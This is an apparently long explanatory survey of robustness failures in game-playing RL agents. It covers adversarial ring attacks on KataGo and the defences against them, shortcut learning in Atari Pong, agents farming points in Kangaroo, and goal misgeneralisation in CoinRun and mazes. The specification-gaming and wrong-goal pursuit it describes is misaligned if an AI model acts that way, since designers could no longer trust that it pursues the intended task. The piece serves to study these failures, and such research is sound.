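| Atari | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stall | 2,434 | 512 | 91% |
| Stall | 2,434 | 4,096 | 5% |
| Ninth round | 7,337 | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth round | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |

All three adversaries build rings. The atari adversary gets the victim to form one held together by bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These joints are normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. The adversary waits until the ring is almost out of liberties and then threatens a joint. The victim connects, which fills its own last liberty, and loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing any of several loose stones.

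The adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim's 512. This extra search does not fully explain their wins, because the atari adversary won 13% of its games even without search.

Training the atari adversary took just under 5% of the 28,296 GPU-days used to train its victim. However, most of that total went to KataGo's original training, and about 6,300 GPU-days went to training the adversaries in the earlier rounds. The atari adversary took five times as much compute as the victim's own training in all nine rounds of defence. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but finding attacks to train against takes much more, and an attacker can always train a new one after the defender has stopped.

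The defence did make attacks harder at high visit counts. The atari adversary's training stalled, and it could not win at 8,192 visits. The original adversary, once it had found its method, quickly learned to beat the unprotected KataGo at high visits. Tseng and colleagues warn against reading too much into the stall, because the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before a sudden jump. The ninth-round adversary can still beat the victim at 65,536 visits, but it benefited from eight earlier rounds against versions of the same victim, and its training took 26% as much compute as the victim's.

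None of the defended programs is human-robust. An amateur can stop the ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Replacing the convolutional network

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable to the ring had convolutional networks, and Wu had suggested that their neighbour-by-neighbour processing contributed to the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two points by two. In every layer, each patch can receive information directly from any other patch on the board.

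Researchers replaced the convolutional core of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer, kept the same inputs and output layers, and trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate its Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877), and at 3,974 with 65,536. It reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals. The website's page on this test, *Vision transformer*, attributes the loss to the Flying Dagger, an opening the transformer had not been specially trained to play. Ryan Li used it to gain an early advantage. He agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, which he lost.

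The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

At 512 visits, the transformer misjudged a ring on a board of only 11 by 11 lines, an error that is hard to attribute to 16 layers being too few to take in a large ring. The team had constructed a position that Black should win, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance on average. When the researchers swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the unbroken ring correctly too.

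A network does not need to be convolutional to have this weakness. The transformer may have learned a similar faulty way of judging groups, since nothing in its design prevents that. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. Their results also suggest that transformers are slightly less vulnerable, since a small convolutional network they trained for comparison became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did.

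Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a larger difference. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) They compared a ten-block convolutional network with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks. Both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid. The hybrid also judged ladders with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. A ladder is a chase that zigzags across the board, so judging one also depends on distant stones.

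These results show that network design affects how well a program reads rings, but not that the hybrid is safe. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and the pure transformer also looked fairly safe until Tseng and colleagues trained one against that network.

### Possible causes

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since convolution is an unlikely cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots. If it fails to detect that a ring is in danger, neither copy is likely to attack the ring, and training can produce a way of judging groups that works in every self-play game. This explanation is plausible, but the team reached it largely by elimination. A direct test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it.

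Ju and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that self-play doesn't fully explain the weakness. Their networks learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, yet the convolutional one still usually lost its rings. That network was far weaker than KataGo, so the comparison is loose. But dangerous rings are rare in both human games and self-play, and this may matter more than the choice of opponent.

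The victim from the nine rounds complicates this explanation, because it had encountered a great many rings. Wu answers, in his comment on *Beyond the Board*, that rings vary enormously. A ring may be large or small, with or without an eye. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing another group for liberties. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play covers them fairly well, and too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. Each new adversary needs to find only one or two of the many remaining gaps.

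Over the nine rounds, the victims seem to have learned particular examples and not the general shape. The group inside the ring was small and alive in the first round, very large in the second, and a minimal diamond in the last. A person who can handle one of these can handle them all, but the victims kept losing to new versions.

Some of the learning did carry over. Over the first four rounds, the victims got steadily better against the adversary that had trained to beat the December 2023 network, although they had never played it. That adversary won only 5% of its games against the final victim. Transfer in the other direction was poor. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. Training on some rings therefore helps with others, but not reliably enough to withstand an opponent that looks for the rings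 it doesn't help with.

No published study has established the cause. Doing so would probably require tracing how a network works out whether a ring is safe, which no existing study has done. Ju and colleagues mapped which points their hybrid draws on when it processes a given point. In one ring position, part of the network focused only on the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, wherever they were on the board. This shows that the network can gather relevant information from far away, but not how it uses that information to judge the ring.

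### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve. The first of a larger series of networks appeared in May 2024, according to the news log of KataGo's training project. Tseng and colleagues did not attack that series because doing so would have required changes to their software.

In 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted them, reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. By contrast, the transformer in Tseng and colleagues' earlier experiment was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei does not mention rings, and nobody appears to have published an attack trained against KataGo's networks of 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the stronger transformers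 still have the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues think a full repair may be possible. Since fixed attacks are easy to stop, they suggest finding more efficient ways to generate attacks, so that a program could train against many more of them. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that might discover attacks unaided, such as the one used to train the Stratego program DeepNash. A third option is to keep updating the program while attackers are learning to beat it. None of the victims in these experiments learned from an adversary's games while that adversary was still training.

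## Atari agents on slightly altered games

Atari experiments test whether agents can handle changes to a game, whereas KataGo loses under the rules it trained on, in positions that self-play rarely produced. Researchers train an agent on a game, slightly change the game's colours, layout or rules, and have the agent play the new version without further training. Agents often do much worse, even when people would consider the new version easier.

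The games were written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. They became a standard benchmark for deep RL after DeepMind's program DQN reached human-level scores on many of them in 2015.

### Breakout with the paddle moved

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C, then a leading deep RL method, on their own copy of the game. They then tested it on four variations:

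- the paddle sits a few pixels higher;
- a wall in the middle of the screen blocks some shots;
- the only target is a group of bricks that reappears somewhere else whenever the ball hits it;
- there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in the air.

One version of A3C received only the screen image. Another also received labels marking which pixels belonged to bricks, balls, walls and parts of the paddle. The researchers compared both with their own program, the Schema Network, which receives a list of objects and learns rules of cause and effect rather than a policy. For example, it learns which colours of brick give a reward when the ball hits them. It chooses actions by working backwards from a reward it could reach.

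| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Higher paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Kansky and colleagues conclude that moving the paddle is enough to confuse A3C. This is plausible, but without a score for A3C on the standard game, nobody can calculate how much skill it lost. It may have had little skill to begin with, because it trained on 200,000 frames, whereas Atari agents now usually train on tens of millions. Its scores also varied widely between episodes. With the higher paddle, the image-only version averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 20.

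The Schema Network had trained only on a smaller board, yet it scored about as well with the higher paddle or the middle wall as on the standard game. These changes don't change how the ball behaves, so the rules the network had learned still applied.

### Editing a game while it runs

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on slightly altered versions of the original Atari games. An Atari game stores its current state, such as where the enemies are, in the console's working memory. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites selected values in that memory while an emulator runs the original program.

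In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey from monkeys, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, it can make the opponent's paddle stand still after returning the ball. Other changes affect only how a game looks. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 25 colour schemes for Breakout, each combining one of five paddle colours with one of five brick colours.

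HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in memory. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because their positions are fixed in the program itself (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026, *JAXtari*). This is one reason many of the changes are simplifications, since removing or freezing an enemy is easier than designing a new level.

Simplifying a game is also a more informative test than making it harder. An agent may score lower on a harder game just because of the difficulty, as people would, but difficulty can't explain a lower score on an easier game.

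The 2025 study tested standard deep RL agents, which learn from screen images, and agents that receive a list of objects and their positions. All trained only on the original games. The researchers averaged scores over 30 episodes per configuration, using agents from three training runs with different random starting values. Scores fell substantially and systematically on the simplified games, across several training algorithms and network designs.

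The *JAXtari* paper, by some of the same researchers, found similar drops in 15 Atari games that the team had rewritten from scratch. The agents were trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm. The changes to the games were more varied than HackAtari's and included new looks, rules and rewards. Only a few agents did better on the altered games.

### Measuring the drop

Atari scores are not comparable between games, so an average over many games needs a common scale. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, use the share of its score that an agent keeps:

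retained share = (altered score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

A Pong match goes to 21 points, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. Measured from the lowest possible margin, an agent that wins by 20 on the original game and loses by 1 on an altered version keeps (−1 + 21) / (20 + 21), or 49%, of its score. On HackAtari's altered games, one of the agents that Derstroff and colleagues tested lost 30% of its score on this kind of measure, although it received exact object positions and did not have to find the objects in an image.

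The measure is misleading when a change removes a source of points. If half the points in a game come from hitting enemies, even a perfect player will lose half its score when the enemies disappear. That drop does not measure generalisation. Human scores on the same altered games provide a check, because people would lose those points too.

### The human comparison

Delfosse and colleagues recruited 160 people for their 2025 study and analysed the results of 128. Each participant played an original game and then an altered version. Unlike the agents, people did not do systematically worse on the simplified games. The researchers present this contrast as evidence that deep RL agents lack a basic part of human intelligence.

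Both the people and the agents played the original game first. This order matters because the people were beginners who were still improving, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. If practice raised a player's score by 20% between the two games and the alteration lowered it by 15%, the score would still rise by 2% (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02), hiding the effect of the alteration. Letting half of the participants start with the altered version would have separated the two effects.

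People also had information that the agents lacked. The sample instruction page in the paper describes the upcoming change to the game. A person who reads that the monkeys are gone can plan for their absence, whereas an agent can only react to the screen.

The human result still has some value despite both problems. People who could already play Pong probably wouldn't need much practice to beat an opponent that stands still. But the study does not measure how much an alteration worsens the performance of a person who gets no warning and has stopped improving.

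### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

Pong provides the clearest evidence about why agents fail. The agent and the computer each move a paddle up and down on opposite sides of the screen. To return the ball, the agent needs to know where it is going. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents appear to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

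The researchers had built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot starts from a list of objects and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, then selects the action. When the researchers looked at the tree for Pong, they found that the agent based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

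This works because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball's height with a short delay. The correlation between the two heights is above 0.99. With a correlation of exactly 0.99, somebody who sees only the opponent's paddle can estimate the ball's height with a typical error of

√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14

times the normal spread of the ball's height. In addition, the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable thing to track. An agent that follows the paddle therefore scores almost as well in training as one that follows the ball, and training has little reason to prefer the ball. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut: it predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about.

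To test this, the team made the opponent invisible to agents trained on ordinary Pong. The opponent played as before, and the ball remained visible. Both the SCoBots and the standard deep agents fell to about the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN, a different algorithm, did about as badly.

For the SCoBots, the decision tree shows the shortcut directly. The evidence about the deep agents is less direct, because a missing paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, which alone might cause a network to fail. The researchers therefore also used the version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so the screen looks normal but the opponent's position no longer reveals the ball's. They cite the results on both versions as evidence against explaining deep agents with importance maps, a common method that highlights the parts of an image influencing a decision. The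 maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and gave no hint of a problem.

A further experiment supports the explanation. The team removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and retrained them. The retrained agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. So the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to play well, but the original agents had not learned to rely on them.

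### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

Kangaroo looks like a similar case but has a different cause. According to the game's documentation, the player is supposed to reach the joey on the top floor. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, as Delfosse and colleagues point out in the same 2024 paper, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Their scores are high compared with people's, though they never complete a level.

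Removing the monkeys makes the rescue easier, but it also removes what the agent had learned to score points from. An agent that stands around on the empty floor has failed at a rescue that its training never encouraged. Better perception would not fix this, because the problem is a mismatch between the game's purpose and its scoring. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, SCoBots did complete the level.

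The two games suggest a test that does not depend on what people find easy, which is whether the best strategy for the original game would still work in the altered one. It would in Pong with an invisible opponent, because a player can still watch the ball and play as before. A large drop in score there means the agent had learned something other than the best strategy or could not apply it to the new image. In Kangaroo without monkeys, the highest-scoring strategy from the original game no longer earns its points, so a drop is much weaker evidence of a failure to generalise.

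### Easier for whom?

People start a new video game already knowing that ladders are for climbing, keys open doors, and things that look alike usually behave alike. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by altering a game so that players could no longer rely on it.

"Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games" used a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The study then redrew the game in several ways without changing the layout, the goal or the shortest route. Each version had 120 players, recruited online, who were told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

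| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
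| All of these visual cues hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players did. When the researchers hid all the cues at once, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many who finished said they had done so only by memorising the game. Since many players dropped out and the time limit was 30 minutes, the average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

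A deep RL agent reacted quite differently. The full game was too hard for it, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one and an agent with an added reward for exploring. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the places where the player can stand did not significantly change how long the agent took to learn. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. They attribute this to the convolutional network, which processes similar patches of an image in similar ways.

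The agent learned far more slowly than people did. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Because the agent learned each version from scratch, the experiment tested how fast it learned, not whether a finished skill transfers. An agent trained on the normal pictures might well have failed if the researchers had then switched the pictures.

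Even so, the results weaken the argument from simplified Atari games to human intelligence. Removing the monkeys makes Kangaroo easier for someone who knows what an enemy is and that fewer enemies mean less danger. But a screen without monkeys is unfamiliar to an agent that has seen them in every game. The agent also cannot learn that the colour of a Breakout paddle is irrelevant if the colour never changes during training. People know this from years of experience with other objects. Because the players have such different histories, the comparison does not show that people would generalise better from the agent's experience alone.

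Human knowledge can also mislead. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot and a princess stood on a platform, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Regardless of how agents compare with people, an agent's score on a game is a poor guide to its score on a close variant of that game. The objection also does not explain away the shortcut in Pong, since no human knowledge is needed to see that the ball's position matters for hitting it. In ordinary Pong the agent had all the information it needed to learn this, but almost no incentive. *Human-level but not human-like*, by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, also concludes that deep RL agents do not use what they see the way people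 do, even when they score as well.

### Reducing the drop

The SCoBots agents still followed the opponent's paddle even though they received a list of objects instead of an image, which should make changes of colour or background irrelevant. They improved only after a person noticed the shortcut and removed the opponent from the list, and this remedy works for only one known shortcut at a time.

Derstroff and colleagues found in October 2026 that how the list describes positions matters a great deal. Most object-based agents receive coordinates measured from a corner of the screen. In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal tracks and collects objects such as cauldrons. If coordinates list the track first and then the distance along it, the player might be at (1, 0) with a cauldron at (1, 5), or at (3, 4) with a cauldron at (3, 9). The correct move is the same in both cases because the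 cauldron is five steps to the right. But the network receives different numbers each time, so it has to learn the same response twice.

The researchers subtract the player's position from every object's position. Both situations then become (0, 5), so whatever the agent learns in one place applies everywhere. They do the same with speeds. The calculation is trivial, adds nothing for the network to learn, and guarantees that shifting the whole scene leaves the agent's decision unchanged.

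The agents trained on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with five training runs per game. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score. The averages use only the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games do not dominate.

| Agent | Positions measured from | Score on original games |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | none (sees the image) | 0.69 |
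| Simple network | corner of the screen | 0.62 |
| Simple network | player | 0.77 |
| Transformer | corner of the screen | 0.54 |
| Transformer | player | 1.10 |

On HackAtari's altered games, the transformer that used positions relative to the player lost 4% of its score, while the same transformer with ordinary coordinates lost 30%. The agents were otherwise identical, so the coordinates must explain the difference.

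A person still has to supply some of the knowledge. The researchers choose the reference object by hand, usually the player, and software reads the exact positions of objects from the game's memory. The Atari results show robustness to shifts in position, but not necessarily to other changes. In Pong, relative coordinates give the agent the vertical distance between the two paddles, the same number that the SCoBots misused, so an agent with these inputs could still learn the shortcut.

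More varied training is another way to address the problem. If the opponent in Pong were sometimes invisible or idle during training, an agent that followed the opponent's paddle would lose points, so training would favour tracking the ball. In the earlier formula, this raises the share of training in which the shortcut fails.

An early experiment by Kansky and colleagues shows that varied training does not always lead to generalisation. They trained A3C on a version of Breakout where bricks of six colours gave a point and bricks of two colours took one away. The bad bricks appeared in random places, so only colour predicted the reward. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A3C showed no preference for the good side and averaged −3.8 points, or 1.6 with the object labels. The Schema Network, with the same amount of training, aimed for the good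 side and averaged 5.8. Scores varied widely between episodes. A3C had seen all the colours many times but apparently did not use them to decide where to aim.

Until recently, creating new versions of an Atari game also took more work, because somebody had to work out which bytes of memory to change. *JAXtari* rewrites the games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, moving Kangaroo's ladders or penalising punching in a few lines of code. The games also run entirely on a graphics processor. An agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour from images, or in under 17 minutes from lists of objects, so researchers can find a shortcut, add a version of the game in which the shortcut fails, and retrain the agent on the same day. However, there are only a handful of these hand-made variations per game, and how well an agent copes with new versions depends heavily on how many different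 ones it has trained on.

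## Training on many environments in CoinRun, Procgen and XLand

Researchers write programs that generate thousands of versions of a game for agents to train on. Agents trained this way do much better on unseen levels, but mostly when those levels differ in ways that the generator varied during training. They can still fail badly when something changes that had stayed the same throughout training.

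### How many levels it takes to close the gap

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. The character dies if it touches an obstacle. A program builds each level from a single number, the seed, which determines the level's length, heights and obstacles, so the researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others.

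Each agent trained for 256 million steps, on a set of levels that ranged from 100 to unlimited. The agent with unlimited levels saw about 2 million different levels. In the same number of steps, an agent with 100 levels would see each one about 20,000 times. The agents used either the three-layer convolutional network that DQN had used on Atari or a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

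| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deep network, training | Deep network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 8,000 | 89 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

When trained on 100 levels, the small and deep networks both solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deep network's generalisation gap fell below 2 percentage points with 4,000 training levels, while the small network needed 16,000.

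The number of training levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In a set of random mazes where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the deep network with added memory still had a gap of about 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, but the gap disappeared at 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap without adding levels to a training set of just 500, by covering random patches of the image with colour and by penalising large parameters. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than either.

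In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to 16 generated games, called Procgen. They trained agents separately on each game and found that closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. In image recognition, by contrast, larger training sets are usually harder to fit. The researchers' explanation is that agents learn skills on the many easy levels in a large set, and that these skills help with the harder ones.

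In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order. The agent started on the first level, moved to the next when it completed one, and returned to the first when it died, much as in an Atari game. In most of the 16 games, it became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, its score collapsed, and they concluded that it had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. A rising training score in a game with fixed levels is therefore weak evidence of skill at the game.

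Variety does close the gap within these games. But the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so by Kirk and colleagues' distinction they were new but not strictly out of distribution. The CoinRun scores are also weaker evidence because the coin is always at the far right. An agent that ignored coins and simply ran right would also solve 98% of new levels if it were good enough at avoiding obstacles.

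### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. This was far more levels than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the gap between training and test performance. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agents jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

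The 100,000 CoinRun training levels varied in other ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward in every level. Nothing in training favoured one over the other, and adding more levels from the same generator would not have changed that.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents miss it far less often in the test, and higher percentages helped further. A rough calculation shows why 2% is enough to help. If an agent that ignores coins still runs into half of the randomly placed ones, it loses 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, of the available reward, and an agent that has otherwise mastered the game has few easier ways to gain 1%. The share of altered levels is not the whole explanation, because Tseng and colleagues' Go program faced ring attacks in a much larger share of its training games and still lost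 to new versions of the attack. Rings vary in many ways at once, while only the position of the coin changes.

Placing the goal at random only near its usual position helps less. The same team trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents went to that corner in tests, wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Agents may well learn more from a few examples in which the shortcut fails completely than from many in which it is slightly off, although the two experiments used different games and do not test this directly.

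### Loss of skill and skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

The CoinRun agents failed because of a shortcut, like the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle. Hiding the paddle reduced the Pong agents to about the level of chance, but the CoinRun agents kept nearly all their skill and used it to reach the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls failures like the Pong agents' capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts incompetently in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently achieves something other than what its designers intended.

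The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. If an agent plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions, a more accurate model will help it act more competently in new situations. But if the agent also misjudges which outcomes are good, the better model will help it reach bad ones more reliably. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident, while a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes.

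Goal misgeneralisation also differs from failures caused by a badly chosen reward. The Atari agents that stayed on the ground floor punching monkeys were doing what the scoring rewarded. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agents scored poorly by it once the coin was moved.

Saying that a network has a goal may sound like an over-interpretation. Langosco and colleagues define it by behaviour, comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

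P(τ | some goal) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(τ | some fixed rule) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d)

In the first sum, R runs over possible goals, and P(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ. In the second, d runs over simple rules that map what the agent sees directly in front of it to a move. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first sum is larger than the second, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

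The researchers tried the definition on paths they had scripted on a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the comparison gave a 99.99% probability that something was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The definition separates clear cases, but the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. For CoinRun they relied on watching what the agents did.

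Some of the results do not fit a single, well-defined goal. The researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the character could pass through. The network's value output was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training, but the agent kept running right through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The part of the network that estimates future reward had therefore learned something like "reach the wall", while the part that chooses actions had learned "go right". The agents also missed the coin slightly less often than calculated for an agent that cannot see coins, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

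In other cases the right goal is unclear. The team trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training gives no basis for calling this a mistake, because a person shown the same examples could not know whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

In another experiment, each key opened one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. It had learned to pursue keys whether or not they helped it open chests.

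### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used small mazes to study how to predict which goal an agent will learn when several fit its training equally well. In each maze, the agent is rewarded for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible targets. For each target, they trained one agent, then trained eight copies of that agent, one on each of eight second targets. Including the originals, this gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents, each with a different training history.

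They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 test objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. Each agent played 100 games with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like an Elo rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure measures how consistent the agents' preferences are, not how well anyone can predict them from training alone, which is harder.

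The researchers propose a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the real network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features. Training on a target raises that target's value to a fixed level, and the features that the network learns more easily get a larger share of the increase.

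As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and start at 0, and that training raises the target's value to 4. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
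| After training on the red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 2 because it is red, so it needs only 2 more points, and half of those go to red. The ring shape ends up with a value of 1, instead of the 2 it would have had if the agent had trained on the red ring alone. Offered the red cross and the red ring, this agent would choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training was entirely on the ring.

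Brown and Young found all three effects in their real agents. Values learned in the first stage persisted, and features shared by both targets became stronger and hindered the learning of new ones. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about convolutional networks.

To test the method's predictions, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. They fitted 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents, and compared the predicted choices with the agents' actual choices. The method had a lower error than every simpler or alternative version they tried. When they fitted the settings only to agents trained in one stage, the method still successfully predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

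This is good evidence that the goals agents learn are not arbitrary. The method is less convincing on the order of training, because a version that ignored the order did almost as well, even though order clearly affected some agents. The study also covers only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. It is not known whether ten numbers, or even a few thousand, could describe a more complex agent.

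Another approach is to change how training levels are chosen. Ordinary training maximises an average, so a rare level in which the shortcut fails hardly counts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a different quantity, regret, which is the best return possible on a level minus the return the agent gets:

regret(π, c) = best possible return in c − R(π, c)

Suppose that the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000 and that the agent always misses it there. If a coin gives a reward of 1, the agent's average return falls by only 0.0001, but its regret on that level is 1, the highest possible. To minimise the worst regret, the agent therefore has to learn to get the coin on that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected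 regret. In its experiments on small grid worlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned wrong goals, and agents trained on levels with high estimated regret did so less often. The existing methods did not always find a policy with minimal regret. They also need a generator that can produce levels that expose a wrong goal, so its designer has to think of letting the coin move.

### XLand: generating the goals as well

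CoinRun's generator changes the layout of a level but never what the player has to do. DeepMind's XLand also generates the goals, which makes it the strongest case for training on varied tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe it as a simulated 3D space of ramps, walls and simple objects, seen through the eyes of the player. A task combines three things:

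- a world, meaning the terrain and the starting positions of objects and players;
- a goal for each player;
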